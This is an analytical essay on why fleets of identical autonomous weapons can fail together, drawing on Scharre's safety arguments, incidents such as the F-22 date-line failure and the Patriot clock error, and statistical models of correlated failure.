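# Correlated failure in fleets of identical autonomous weapons, compared with human soldiers

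## The comparison between a fleet of machines and a body of soldiers

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Copies of one design carry the same software, and so the same flaws. A fleet is all the units in service that run the same software or model. Tests of a single machine cannot show whether a whole fleet could fail together in a way that a body of soldiers would not. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than the units' separate failure rates would imply.

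An army could assign the same task to human soldiers or to a fleet of autonomous weapons. In the first case, a thousand soldiers with anti-tank weapons hold a long front in farming country. They have orders to fire on enemy rocket launchers, which are carried on lorries, and to leave all other traffic alone. In spring, farmers begin hauling irrigation pipe, and a lorry stacked with pipe looks much like a launcher at a distance in bad light. Some soldiers, say twenty, will fire on one because they are short of sleep, frightened, or never learned the launchers' silhouettes. Others will hesitate, look again, or remember driving past the same farm a few days earlier. The twenty mistakes are terrible for the people in the lorries, but they happen on different roads and for different reasons.

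Suppose a thousand copies of one machine are placed along the same front with the same instruction, and over a year of ordinary traffic the machine misidentifies fewer vehicles than the soldiers do. But its developers never trained it on lorries carrying pipe, and its software classifies that load as a launcher. For months this makes no difference, because no pipe is on the roads. When the season changes and pipe lorries appear, every machine that meets one fires on it.

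The misclassification is a shared fault, a flaw present in every copy of a design whether or not anything has triggered it yet. The hauling season is a common trigger, an event or condition that many units meet at about the same time and that sets off the fault. A mass failure requires both. If only one pipe lorry had turned up each year, the same fault would have produced an occasional error that looked like an error anyone might make.

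Correlation is how much the behaviour of one unit reveals about the behaviour of the others. If a soldier fires on a lorry carrying pipes, the commander learns little about what a soldier ten kilometres away would do, but if a machine does so, the commander knows that the rest of the fleet will do the same on meeting the same load. The example builds in this difference by assuming that soldiers err for separate reasons. Whether real soldiers do is a large part of what the evidence has to settle.

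Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned a command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the American armed forces. A memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability and assigns it to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Building cheaply and at scale tends to mean making many copies of a few designs.

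### Delegating force

Delegating force means letting another person or a machine decide what to attack, within limits set beforehand. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre similarly describes autonomy as a person handing a task to a machine. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He wrote the report at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

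Commanders delegated the use of force long before autonomous weapons existed. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Scharre pointed out that nobody could give orders directly to each of 10,000 soldiers, which is largely why armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions. The people who receive an order fill in what it leaves out, and some orders are deliberately vague. Soldiers told that they may defend themselves but must not start a war can usually work out what that means in their situation. Scharre was not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he said they might.

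When a commander gives an order to a thousand soldiers, each one judges what it means. A thousand copies of one machine all apply a single interpretation, which the developers settled when they finished the software.

How much a commander hands over to a machine depends on what the human operator still does. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops until a person approves the next step, so the human is "in the loop". In supervised operation, the machine carries on unless the person watching it steps in, and the human is "on the loop". In fully autonomous operation, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time, and the human is "out of the loop".

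The American military defines these categories slightly differently. The Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if an operator supervises it. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The machine in the example hunts for any launcher, so it is an autonomous weapon even under constant supervision. These definitions date from January 2023, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.

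American policy does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that even before the 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human to approve each engagement. The department asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and for most autonomous weapons it requires senior officials to approve the system before formal development and again before fielding.

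A weapon's hardware also does not determine how much control a human operator has over it. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognise and track targets by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The V2U, a Russian drone that appeared in February 2025, can reportedly find, track and attack a target with no operator at all. A change of policy could move the same machine from one arrangement to another overnight. A shared fault would remain in the software, but its effects could spread more or less widely before a person had the chance to stop them.

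### Scharre's argument

Scharre writes only about safety, leaving law and ethics aside. He assumes that the weapon does its job lawfully under most conditions and accepts that it may fail less often than a weapon under human control, so his argument does not depend on the weapon being bad at its task.

A software flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to be present in every identical unit, so if an enemy can hack one, or an odd circumstance can confuse it, the others are probably vulnerable too. People "tend to be idiosyncratic", he writes, and two of them in the same situation may reach quite different conclusions. One person's mistake can kill many, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make the same mistake in the same way. A low error rate per unit is therefore not very reassuring, because a fleet that fails rarely but all at once could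 kill large numbers of civilians, attack its own side (fratricide) or unintentionally escalate a crisis.

The usual way of comparing soldiers with machines makes correlated failure easy to miss. Running one machine and then one soldier through ten thousand trials shows which errs more often, but not whether a thousand machines would err at the same time. Two forces can have the same average number of wrongful attacks over ten years, even if one commits a few every month and the other commits all of its attacks in a single afternoon.

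Scharre offers no data for his remark about human idiosyncrasy. It may well be right, but half the comparison depends on it. He is also comparing autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, so the human he has in mind is mostly an operator approving shots, not a rifleman. He does not distinguish between the protection that comes from operators differing from one another and the protection that comes from an operator being able to call a halt. Each is useful without the other, since one attentive operator with a working off switch can help even if all operators think alike, and differences in judgment among a thousand soldiers can help even if none of them can stop the others.

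### Aggregate damage potential

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the damage a malfunctioning weapon could do before anyone could correct it. This depends partly on the weapon's inherent hazard, which is determined by its armament and the kind of target it attacks. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. Damage potential also depends on the time between the start of the failure and its correction, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

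He illustrates this with four weapons that attack enemy radars. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software, and he supposes that they share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM is an existing homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes. An operator fires it at a particular radar, so it could hit a wrong target only if one were in front of it during that short flight. After one bad shot, the operator can stop firing. The Harpy, also an existing weapon, circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, looking for a radar to dive into. This gives it far more opportunity to find a wrong target. Each Harpy can hit only one target, but the operator may not be able to recall others already in the air.

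The other two are hypothetical drones that return to base. One searches as widely as a Harpy but needs a person to approve each target, which keeps its damage potential close to the HARM's. The other attacks without human approval. It carries several missiles, might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles, and could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

Aggregate damage potential is the combined damage potential of all the weapons of one type in operation at once, assuming they begin to fail together. It depends as much on the number of weapons as on their explosive power, so a small, cheap weapon can have a large aggregate damage potential if enough are in operation. A faulty Harpy can destroy one wrong target, so a hundred faulty Harpies in the air can destroy a hundred, perhaps before anyone has understood what happened to the first.

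Aggregate damage potential, however, describes only the worst case, in which every unit fails and finds something to hit. The probability that a fleet would come close to that level of harm depends on how strongly the units' failures are correlated, which Scharre does not quantify.

### Three claims in one comparison

The comparison between fleets and soldiers bundles together three claims, and each could be true without the others.

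One claim is that machine failures are correlated. Identical software gives every machine the same flaws, but a flaw causes a failure only when something triggers it. Machines in different places encounter different roads and weather, and their sensors vary in age. A flaw triggered only by a rare combination of these conditions might cause three machines in a thousand to fail. It is therefore useful to ask which flaws have triggers that reach most of the fleet at about the same time.

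Human failures can also be correlated. Soldiers in one army have the same training, take orders from the same headquarters and often rely on the same intelligence reports. If a briefing had told all thousand soldiers that the enemy was disguising launchers as pipe lorries, far more than twenty would have fired. Scharre doubts that thousands of people would make precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way, but that doesn't rule out a mass failure, because three hundred soldiers could fire on farm lorries for slightly different reasons.

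The remaining claim is that soldiers check one another, so that when one is about to fire on the wrong lorry, somebody nearby notices and says so. Scharre does not argue this. He comes closest when he observes that people can disregard an order that makes no sense, for instance by assuming that a radio message telling them to attack friendly forces is an enemy trick. This example involves one person checking an order rather than soldiers catching each other's errors. The distinction matters because mutual checking could rescue a force whose members all tend towards the same mistake, provided that some of them recover in time to speak up. Soldiers might also err independently and never correct each other.

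In engineering, redundancy means having more than one component able to do or check the same task. A thousand identical machines have a lot of redundancy against enemy fire, since another can take over from any that the enemy destroys, but almost none against a shared fault, because the replacement has it too. A single event can also disable all the spares, even if they have no fault in common. Scharre cites the Fukushima nuclear plant, where one tsunami knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators.

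Diversity means that the components differ in ways that make them unlikely to fail for the same reason. If the claims about people are right, an army gets some diversity from its recruits at no extra cost. A buyer of machines has to pay for separately developed designs and hope that they do not share faults. The White House memorandum criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and calls for AI models from several, but its reasons are access to the best models and the risk that a supplier might cut off or alter a system. A second vendor would help with those problems, but it would help with the mistaking of pipe lorries for launchers only if its design had learned to tell them apart.

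## How one fault makes many machines fail at once

In the lorry example, every machine had the fault from the day it entered service, and nobody found out until farmers began moving pipe. Shared faults in real weapons tend to have a similar history. Somebody makes a mistake or leaves something out, and every copy has the same fault. Testers miss it, or they find it and nobody acts. Eventually some event sets it off. That event mostly determines whether a hundred machines fail in the same minute or one fails every few months.

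### How faults get in and stay in

Many faults are ordinary coding errors. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code industry-wide, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases where developers test rigorously. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the rigorous rates would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though most would probably never matter. NASA got the space shuttle's errors down to zero, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thinks doing the same for programs with many millions of lines would take an unfeasible amount of labour.

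Other faults arise before anyone writes code, when developers decide what the system must do. *Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review on how software contributes to military accidents, finds that such a fault contributed to the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that tracks and classifies aircraft. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pressed for the display to show how an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without that feature, operators had to compare readings from different times and calculate the change in their heads or on scratch paper. Crews on every ship with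 the same display had to do this, but probably few had to do it within four minutes as a possible attacker approached.

A system that learns from examples can also develop a fault from gaps in those examples, as the machines on the farm road did. A software update can put a fault into a fleet that was working well the day before.

Every copy of a program has exactly the same faults as the master version. Rifles from one production line differ slightly in their springs and barrels, so firing a hundred of them may reveal a bad batch. But testers who run a hundred copies of one program through the same test learn almost nothing more than they would from running one. They have to vary the conditions instead, and there are always more conditions than tests. Scharre quotes the US Air Force chief scientist's office, which reported in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states to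 test them all.

The Aegis trials did not vary conditions much. *Machine Failing* describes a contractor's land-based test site that could not fire missiles, and test ranges on which threats came only from a predictable area. Crews could also guess when the next threat was coming, because aircraft left the area beforehand.

A fault can also persist because nobody repairs it. Scharre relies on normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that systems with many closely connected parts will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. *Machine Failing* disputes how well the theory fits the military record. In several well-known accidents, users or engineers had noticed the fault beforehand, but the way the Pentagon buys software gave them little chance to change it. Contractors wrote the program to a fixed specification and let soldiers try it only near the end, when redesign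 was expensive.

The disagreement matters in practice for a fleet. If somebody already knows about most shared faults, better communication between users and developers would remove many of them before they spread. Otherwise, the buyer has to assume that some remain in the fleet.

### The F-22s at the date line

In February 2007 the US Air Force sent F-22 fighters overseas for the first time, from Hawaii to Okinawa in Japan. Their computers failed as the jets crossed the International Date Line. Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reprints a CNN interview in which Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, said that the jets had lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. The pilots tried and failed to reset the computers, then followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii.

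Accounts of the incident disagree about how many jets were involved and how serious the fault was. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) says six jets, Scharre says eight, and FlightGlobal says twelve turned back. The Air Force played the matter down at first. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) quotes the general in command calling it "a minor issue", and *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), an official release, mentions only a software issue that affected navigation. Shepperd thought the pilots could have been in real trouble in bad weather or without their tankers. He was commenting from a television studio, but the Air Force's fuller account afterwards, which described crippled navigation and failed reboots, is closer to his view than to the general's.

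The jets failed at the same time because they crossed the International Date Line together. By March the Air Force was correcting the software in roughly 87 F-22s, so presumably about 75 or more others had carried the same error without trouble because they had never crossed the line. If the Air Force had sent its jets to Japan one at a time, a month apart, the first would have turned back and the rest would have waited for the repair.

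Backup equipment did not help. Shepperd pointed out that a modern aircraft has multiple systems, and on this flight they failed at the same time. The F-22s all had the same problem, so none could lead the others home. The tankers could lead them because their design and software were different.

### Patriot batteries in 2003 and 1991

The Patriot air-defence system's failures during the invasion of Iraq were more spread out. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to *Machine Failing*, these three incidents made up a quarter of the system's twelve engagements in the war.

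Patriot batteries shared the same technology for telling friendly aircraft from threats, and it worked poorly. A Defense Science Board task force concluded this in 2005, noting that the problem had already surfaced in training exercises. It was "puzzled" that nobody had put in a robust fix. Pilots also knew about the problem and feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

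The fault could kill someone only if a friendly aircraft came within range and a crew accepted the machine's identification. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. These encounters were scattered, so the failures happened one at a time over about ten days. Twelve engagements are too few to show how strongly the batteries' errors were correlated.

The F/A-18 case involved another flaw. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", false trajectories that looked like ballistic missiles. *Machine Failing* concedes that this flaw fits Perrow's theory fairly well. The problem arose only when the Army deployed more batteries, so testers could have examined a single battery for years without finding it.

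In 1991 the Patriot had a different fault, which grew worse the longer each battery had been switched on. The computer kept time by counting tenths of a second and converting the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds per count. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives the accumulated error as 0.0275 seconds after eight hours (288,000 counts) and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours (3.6 million counts).

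On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours, and its clock had drifted by about a third of a second. A Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the error made the system look for an incoming Iraqi Scud in the wrong place. The missile hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans.

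Every Patriot with this software had the same fault, but the risk on a given day depended on how long the battery had been running. One restarted that morning would have had a timing error of a few hundredths of a second at most, and would probably have tracked the missile normally. Identical code can behave differently in units that are in different states, which gives a fleet some accidental variety. An army should not count on this variety, because a campaign of missile attacks gives every crew the same reason to leave its system running, and the errors then grow together.

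Specialists knew about the clock fault. *Machine Failing* reports that they had written a correction, but it did not get priority because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long without a restart. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

### Drone boats off California

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 uncrewed boats from a combat ship off California. The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. More than a dozen of them failed to carry out their missions. They rejected their inputs and automatically went into idle as a fail-safe, which left them motionless in the water and a hazard to the other vessels in the exercise. Towing them ashore took until nine the next morning. *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (Holliday et al., 2025) reported the episode in The Wall Street Journal.

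The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in the follow-up report, which the Journal saw, four sailors complained that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted.

Little is public about the cause. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky relays the company's reply about what is apparently the same incident. Anduril said that several uncrewed vessels had to be towed ashore because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. It added that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to surface. None of this explains which inputs the boats rejected, or why some boats stopped and others apparently did not. The fault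 may have been in Lattice itself, in its setup for the exercise, or in a message sent to many boats at once. Some shared cause is very likely, because a dozen unrelated breakdowns on the same night would be a strange coincidence. But the incident is weaker evidence about identical code than the F-22 case.

The fail-safe also made things worse. A single boat that receives a confusing command probably should stop, but a dozen boats that stop at once block the water for everybody else, much as Waymo's driverless taxis blocked San Francisco streets during a power cut in December 2025. Scharre, who credits the point to John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, writes that a weapon that no longer responds to commands can disrupt operations even if it never fires, rather like a minefield.

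A month after the failed exercise, a single boat went out of control at a test nearby, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). Support vessels were towing autonomous boats out to sea with their autonomy switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that disabled its safety lock, and its autonomy mode came on. The software, made by the contractor L3Harris, required the boat to keep 80 metres from all other objects, which was impossible under tow. The boat sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat. The towboat's captain went into the water, and the autonomous boat turned back towards him before another captain put his own vessel between them. The captain in the water escaped without serious injury.

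The 80-metre rule makes sense in open water. Other boats with the same software presumably had it too, and would probably have behaved in much the same way if they had received the same message under tow. The operator's mistake reached only one boat, so only one went out of control. Operators of a large fleet would naturally want to send one command to a whole group, but a control system that allowed this would also let one mistake reach every boat in the group.

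Failures can also spread between machines from different manufacturers. Jeans reported for Reuters that a drone boat stalled during a Navy test in July 2025 and, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a rival manufacturer's boat smashed into it and vaulted over its deck.

### What software changes

Weapons had shared faults long before they had software. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran about ten feet deeper than its setting and so often passed under its target. Its magnetic exploder, meant to go off beneath a ship's keel, tended to fire too early or not at all. Its contact exploder often failed on a square hit, which was what captains tried hardest to get. The faults hid one another, because a torpedo that passed under a ship did not test its contact exploder. The Navy had done very little live testing, partly to save money, and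 its ordnance bureau at first blamed the crews. Submariners demonstrated the depth error in June 1942 by firing torpedoes through a fishing net in Australia. The Navy did not correct the contact exploder until the autumn of 1943.

All the Navy's torpedoes had the same design flaws, and firing them was enough to expose the flaws. But the firings took place weeks and hundreds of miles apart, so each captain saw only a few misses, which could have been bad luck or bad aim. Scattered failures do less damage at any one time than simultaneous ones, but they take longer to recognise as one fault, and the Navy kept sending submarines to sea with the same torpedo.

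Software can spread a fault much faster than manufacturing did. Factories took months to turn out a stock of faulty torpedoes, while a company can now change a whole fleet in an afternoon without touching the machines. *How Anduril Is Transforming Defense Technology*, from the National Association of Manufacturers, describes Anduril's platforms as providing "rapid, continuous updates anywhere around the world". Updates that fast could have helped the batteries in Saudi Arabia in 1991.

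A faulty update can introduce a fault and trigger it at the same moment, wherever the machines are and whatever they are doing. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians still had to repair many of the machines by hand because they could not start up to download a correction.

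Machines with different programs can still fail together if they rely on the same data. If two manufacturers' drones take their list of enemy vehicles from one database, a wrong entry causes the same error in both. A fault in a shared time signal or navigation service can also affect both, and an enemy can tamper with these services.

Faults in learned models are also harder to find. Engineers identified the F-22 problem within hours, and Shepperd attributed it to an error in a couple of lines of code. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition, has no line of code that defines what a rocket launcher looks like. It learns from large sets of examples and stores the result as millions or billions of numbers, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular answer.

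Scharre describes a 2015 experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune on networks that generally recognised objects about as well as people did. The researchers showed them images that looked to humans like static or wavy lines, and the networks identified these as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Newer networks are far more capable, but the result shows why a machine's stated confidence is a poor safeguard against a shared fault. If a drone identifies a pipe lorry as a launcher with high confidence, a rule requiring it to ask for help when its confidence is low will not stop it, and every copy will make the same mistake with the same confidence.

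Repair is also harder. Developers usually retrain the model with better examples. This may fix the error with the lorries, but it changes the numbers throughout the network and can introduce mistakes elsewhere, so the developers have to repeat their tests before sending the new version to the fleet.

### How many machines run the same software

The available figures are imprecise. Anduril describes its products as a family of autonomous systems for land, sea and air, "powered by Lattice". A former employee wrote in Colossus that the company had more than 30 products and "thousands of fielded systems" by autumn 2024. Some of these are sensors, not weapons. In November 2025 the US Army chose Lattice as its next fire-control platform for shooting down drones, according to OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025). That extends the software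 to a task in which machines may have only seconds to react.

Individual deliveries are smaller. Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones in 2025. Ukraine received around 100 of the company's Altius drones in 2023, but the Journal reported that some of its front-line soldiers stopped using them in 2024 because they crashed or missed their targets. Manson writes that the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which bought several makes of drone, aimed to deliver thousands by August 2025 but delivered hundreds.

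Auterion, another maker of drone software, gave a much larger number in July 2025, when it said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. That was a delivery plan, so it does not show how many kits were ever in use at once.

The machines are also moving closer to live weapons. The June 2025 accident involved a type of boat called the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). Manson writes that the people behind Replicator were not yet comfortable at that time putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. By July 2026, the Navy had taken the same type of boat into a live-fire exercise, as Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*.

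None of these totals is broken down by software version, which a commander would need to know to judge how far a fault could spread. Two products that both use Lattice may not share all their code. A drone boat needs steering software that an anti-drone gun doesn't, so a steering fault would affect only the boats, while a fault in the software that passes messages between machines could affect both. Boats of the same model can also run different software. In the June test, some GARCs ran Anduril's software and others ran L3Harris's, so they count as two fleets when judging how far a software fault could spread.

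## What correlation does to the probability of a mass failure

The number of machines that run one software version limits how many can fail together, but it does not give the odds of reaching that limit. Suppose a commander puts 1,000 machines on the farm roads, and each has a 1% chance per month of an unintended engagement. That is the Pentagon's term for a use of force against people or objects that human operators did not intend to target. The fleet will average 10 of these errors a month, whether they happen one at a time or all at once.

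### Two fleets with the same average

If the machines err independently, the monthly total behaves like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. Most months have between 4 and 16 errors. The chance of 100 or more in a month is about 1 in 10⁶⁴.

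Now suppose the machines err only on pipe lorries, which appear on every road in one month out of a hundred. All 1,000 machines err in that month, and none err in the other 99. The average is still 10 errors a month, but the standard deviation is now 99.5. Someone who followed a single machine from either fleet would find the same 1% error rate.

Identical software can produce both fleets. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why a program whose faults do not change can still have a probability of failure. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs it, but which inputs it will receive is uncertain. They treat every situation a program could meet as a point in a very large space and mark the points it cannot handle. The probability of failure is the probability that the next situation is one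 of the marked points.

A thousand copies of a weapon fail in the same situations. They fail together if they all meet one of those situations at once, as the F-22s did at the date line, and separately if each encounters different situations over time, as the Patriot batteries mostly did in 2003. A change of season or deployment can therefore raise the correlation even if the code stays the same.

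### Between the extremes

Real fleets fall somewhere between these two. The correlation coefficient, ρ, measures where a fleet falls, from 0 when two units' failures are unrelated to 1 when they always fail together. If each unit errs with probability p, the chance that a second unit errs, given that the first has, is p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 1%, even a low correlation of 0.05 means that one machine's error raises the chance of error in any other machine from 1% to about 6%.

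Its effect on the whole fleet is large. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the relevant formula in order to study language models that answer the same question many times, but it holds for any group of yes-or-no outcomes with a common probability and a common correlation. If K is the number of errors among N units, then

Var(K) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where Var(K) is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Each unit contributes p(1 − p), or 0.0099, so the 1,000 machines contribute 9.9 between them. Every pair of machines also contributes a little if their errors are correlated, and there are a great many pairs. At ρ = 0.05 the pairs add about 494 to the 9.9. The standard deviation rises from 3.1 to about 22.5.

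The share of machines that err varies as much as it would among N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent machines, which comes to just under 20. Adding machines hardly reduces this variability, because this effective number of machines can never exceed 1/ρ. In a fleet of a million with the same correlation, the share would still vary as much as it would among 20 independent machines. Bay and Yearick point out that the idea is an old one from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it to correct for the tendency of members of the same household to give similar answers.

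Calculating the chance of 100 or more errors requires a model of how the errors bunch together, because the variance alone does not determine it. A common choice is the beta-binomial model, which assumes that each month has its own error rate, shared by all the machines, and that the machines err independently at that rate. The monthly rates follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). An average of 1% and a ρ of 0.05 require α = 0.19 and β = 18.81. With these values, the shared rate is below 0.1% in about half of all months and above 10% in roughly one month out of 75.

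The table applies these formulas to the fleet of 1,000, always with an average of 10 errors a month.

| ρ | Standard deviation | Effective number of units | Chance of at least one error | Chance of 100 or more errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 1,000 | 99.996% | about 1 in 10⁶⁴ |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 91 | 91% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 22.5 | 20 | 53% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 44.6 | 5 | 20% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 99.5 | 1 | 1% | 1% |

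At ρ = 0.05, a commander should expect a month with 100 or more errors about once in six years, whereas with independent errors such a month is practically impossible. More reliable machines reduce this risk, but not to the level of an independent fleet. If each machine erred only 0.1% of the time, with the same correlation, the chance of 100 or more errors would be about 0.1%, which is still far higher than for 1,000 independent units that err ten times as often.

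The last column rises and then falls as correlation increases. When correlation is perfect, mass failures are rarer than at ρ = 0.2, but each one involves the entire fleet. No pattern of correlation could raise the chance of 100 or more errors in a month above 10%, because those months alone would then bring the average above 10 errors a month.

### How large ρ might be

Nobody has published a value of ρ for a fleet of autonomous weapons. The nearest evidence on identical software comes from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records in which this arrangement survived 82% of software failures. Many of those failures occurred only when a machine was in a particular internal state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state at once. If the other 18% brought down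 both copies, ρ was near 0.2.

That figure may be too low for a machine that misidentifies vehicles. A second copy can easily avoid a crash that depends on the momentary state of an operating system, but if one machine misidentifies a lorry stacked with pipe, the next will probably make the same mistake. In an experiment that Littlewood and colleagues also describe, Ammann and Knight took inputs on which programs had failed and tried again with slightly altered versions. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A fleet therefore probably has a different ρ for each fault it carries.

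Nuclear engineers have much better records, though mostly for hardware. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for motor-driven pumps at American nuclear plants. Where a plant has two pumps for one job, about 1.1% of failures to start affect both. The share is 1.5% for failures caused by design, construction or manufacturing errors, and 3.5% for those caused by the environment. These shares are small, but they come from an industry that works hard to keep its backup equipment from failing together.

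Lagos and Ávila (2026) give a similar range in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*. In well-designed redundant equipment, typically between 1% and 10% of a component's failures come from events that also affect its partner. They note that the figure is higher when components share an environment, a design or maintenance; a fleet of weapons on one front shares all three.

Even the nuclear industry is running short of data on shared-cause failures. Ma and colleagues count 164 at American plants from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but it makes the remaining risk harder to estimate. An army would have no such record for a new weapon.

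People's errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters, and reports an average of 0.77 between those of three older language models from different companies. Forecasters who predict world events can all be surprised by the same news, so the human range does not apply directly to soldiers looking at lorries. It is still a reason to treat the row for ρ = 0 as an ideal rather than a description of an army.

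### The same ρ with different disasters

Two fleets can have the same average number of errors and the same ρ but still face very different risks. Suppose the machines work in 20 blocks of 50. Each month, each block has a 1% chance that all its machines err together, independently of the other blocks. The average correlation across all pairs of machines is about 0.05, and the standard deviation is about 22, almost the same as before. But the chance that at least one machine errs is now 18%, and the chance of 100 or more errors is 1.7%. An army that bought 20 separate designs might get this pattern, but only if the designs' faults were unrelated.

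In another fleet, the machines normally err independently, but a rare event, such as a bad update, makes all of them fail. If this event has a probability of about 1 in 2,000 each month, ρ is 0.05. At least one machine will err in almost every month. The chance of 100 or more errors in a month is about 0.05%, far lower than in the beta-binomial fleet, but in such a month all 1,000 machines fail. In the beta-binomial fleet, the chance that even half the machines fail together is below one in ten million.

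Lagos and Ávila compared six models of simultaneous failure that agree exactly on how any two components behave. In systems of 30 components with pairwise dependence set at 5%, the average number that failed in the first failure event was 1.05 in one model and 1.91 in another. At 50% dependence, the averages ranged from 1.94 to 15. Data about pairs therefore cannot show which model is right, and the differences between the models grow with the number of components.

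The 1.4% therefore illustrates how quickly the risk can grow, and a buyer should not use it as a forecast. The beta-binomial suits a fleet whose conditions get gradually better or worse from month to month, but it is a poor fit for software that either contains a certain fault or does not. To estimate the chance that most of a fleet fails, analysts would have to list the events that could reach every machine and judge how likely each one is, because no formula based on ρ can supply that information.

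### Uncertainty that every copy shares

Correlation also arises because nobody knows the true error rate of a new design, and every copy has the same rate, whatever it is.

Suppose that after testing, engineers think the monthly error rate is either 0.2% or 1.8%, with equal probability. Their best estimate is 1%, as before. Suppose also that the machines err quite independently once the rate is fixed. The fleet will commit about 2 errors a month if the engineers are lucky and about 18 if they are not. It will almost never commit 10. Writing θ for the unknown rate, the variance of the monthly total is

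Var(K) = N × E[θ(1 − θ)] + N² × Var(θ)

where E means the average over the rates that the engineers think possible. The first term, about 9.8, is the ordinary scatter of independent errors. The second, which is 64, comes from not knowing the rate. Together they give a standard deviation of 8.6 instead of 3.1.

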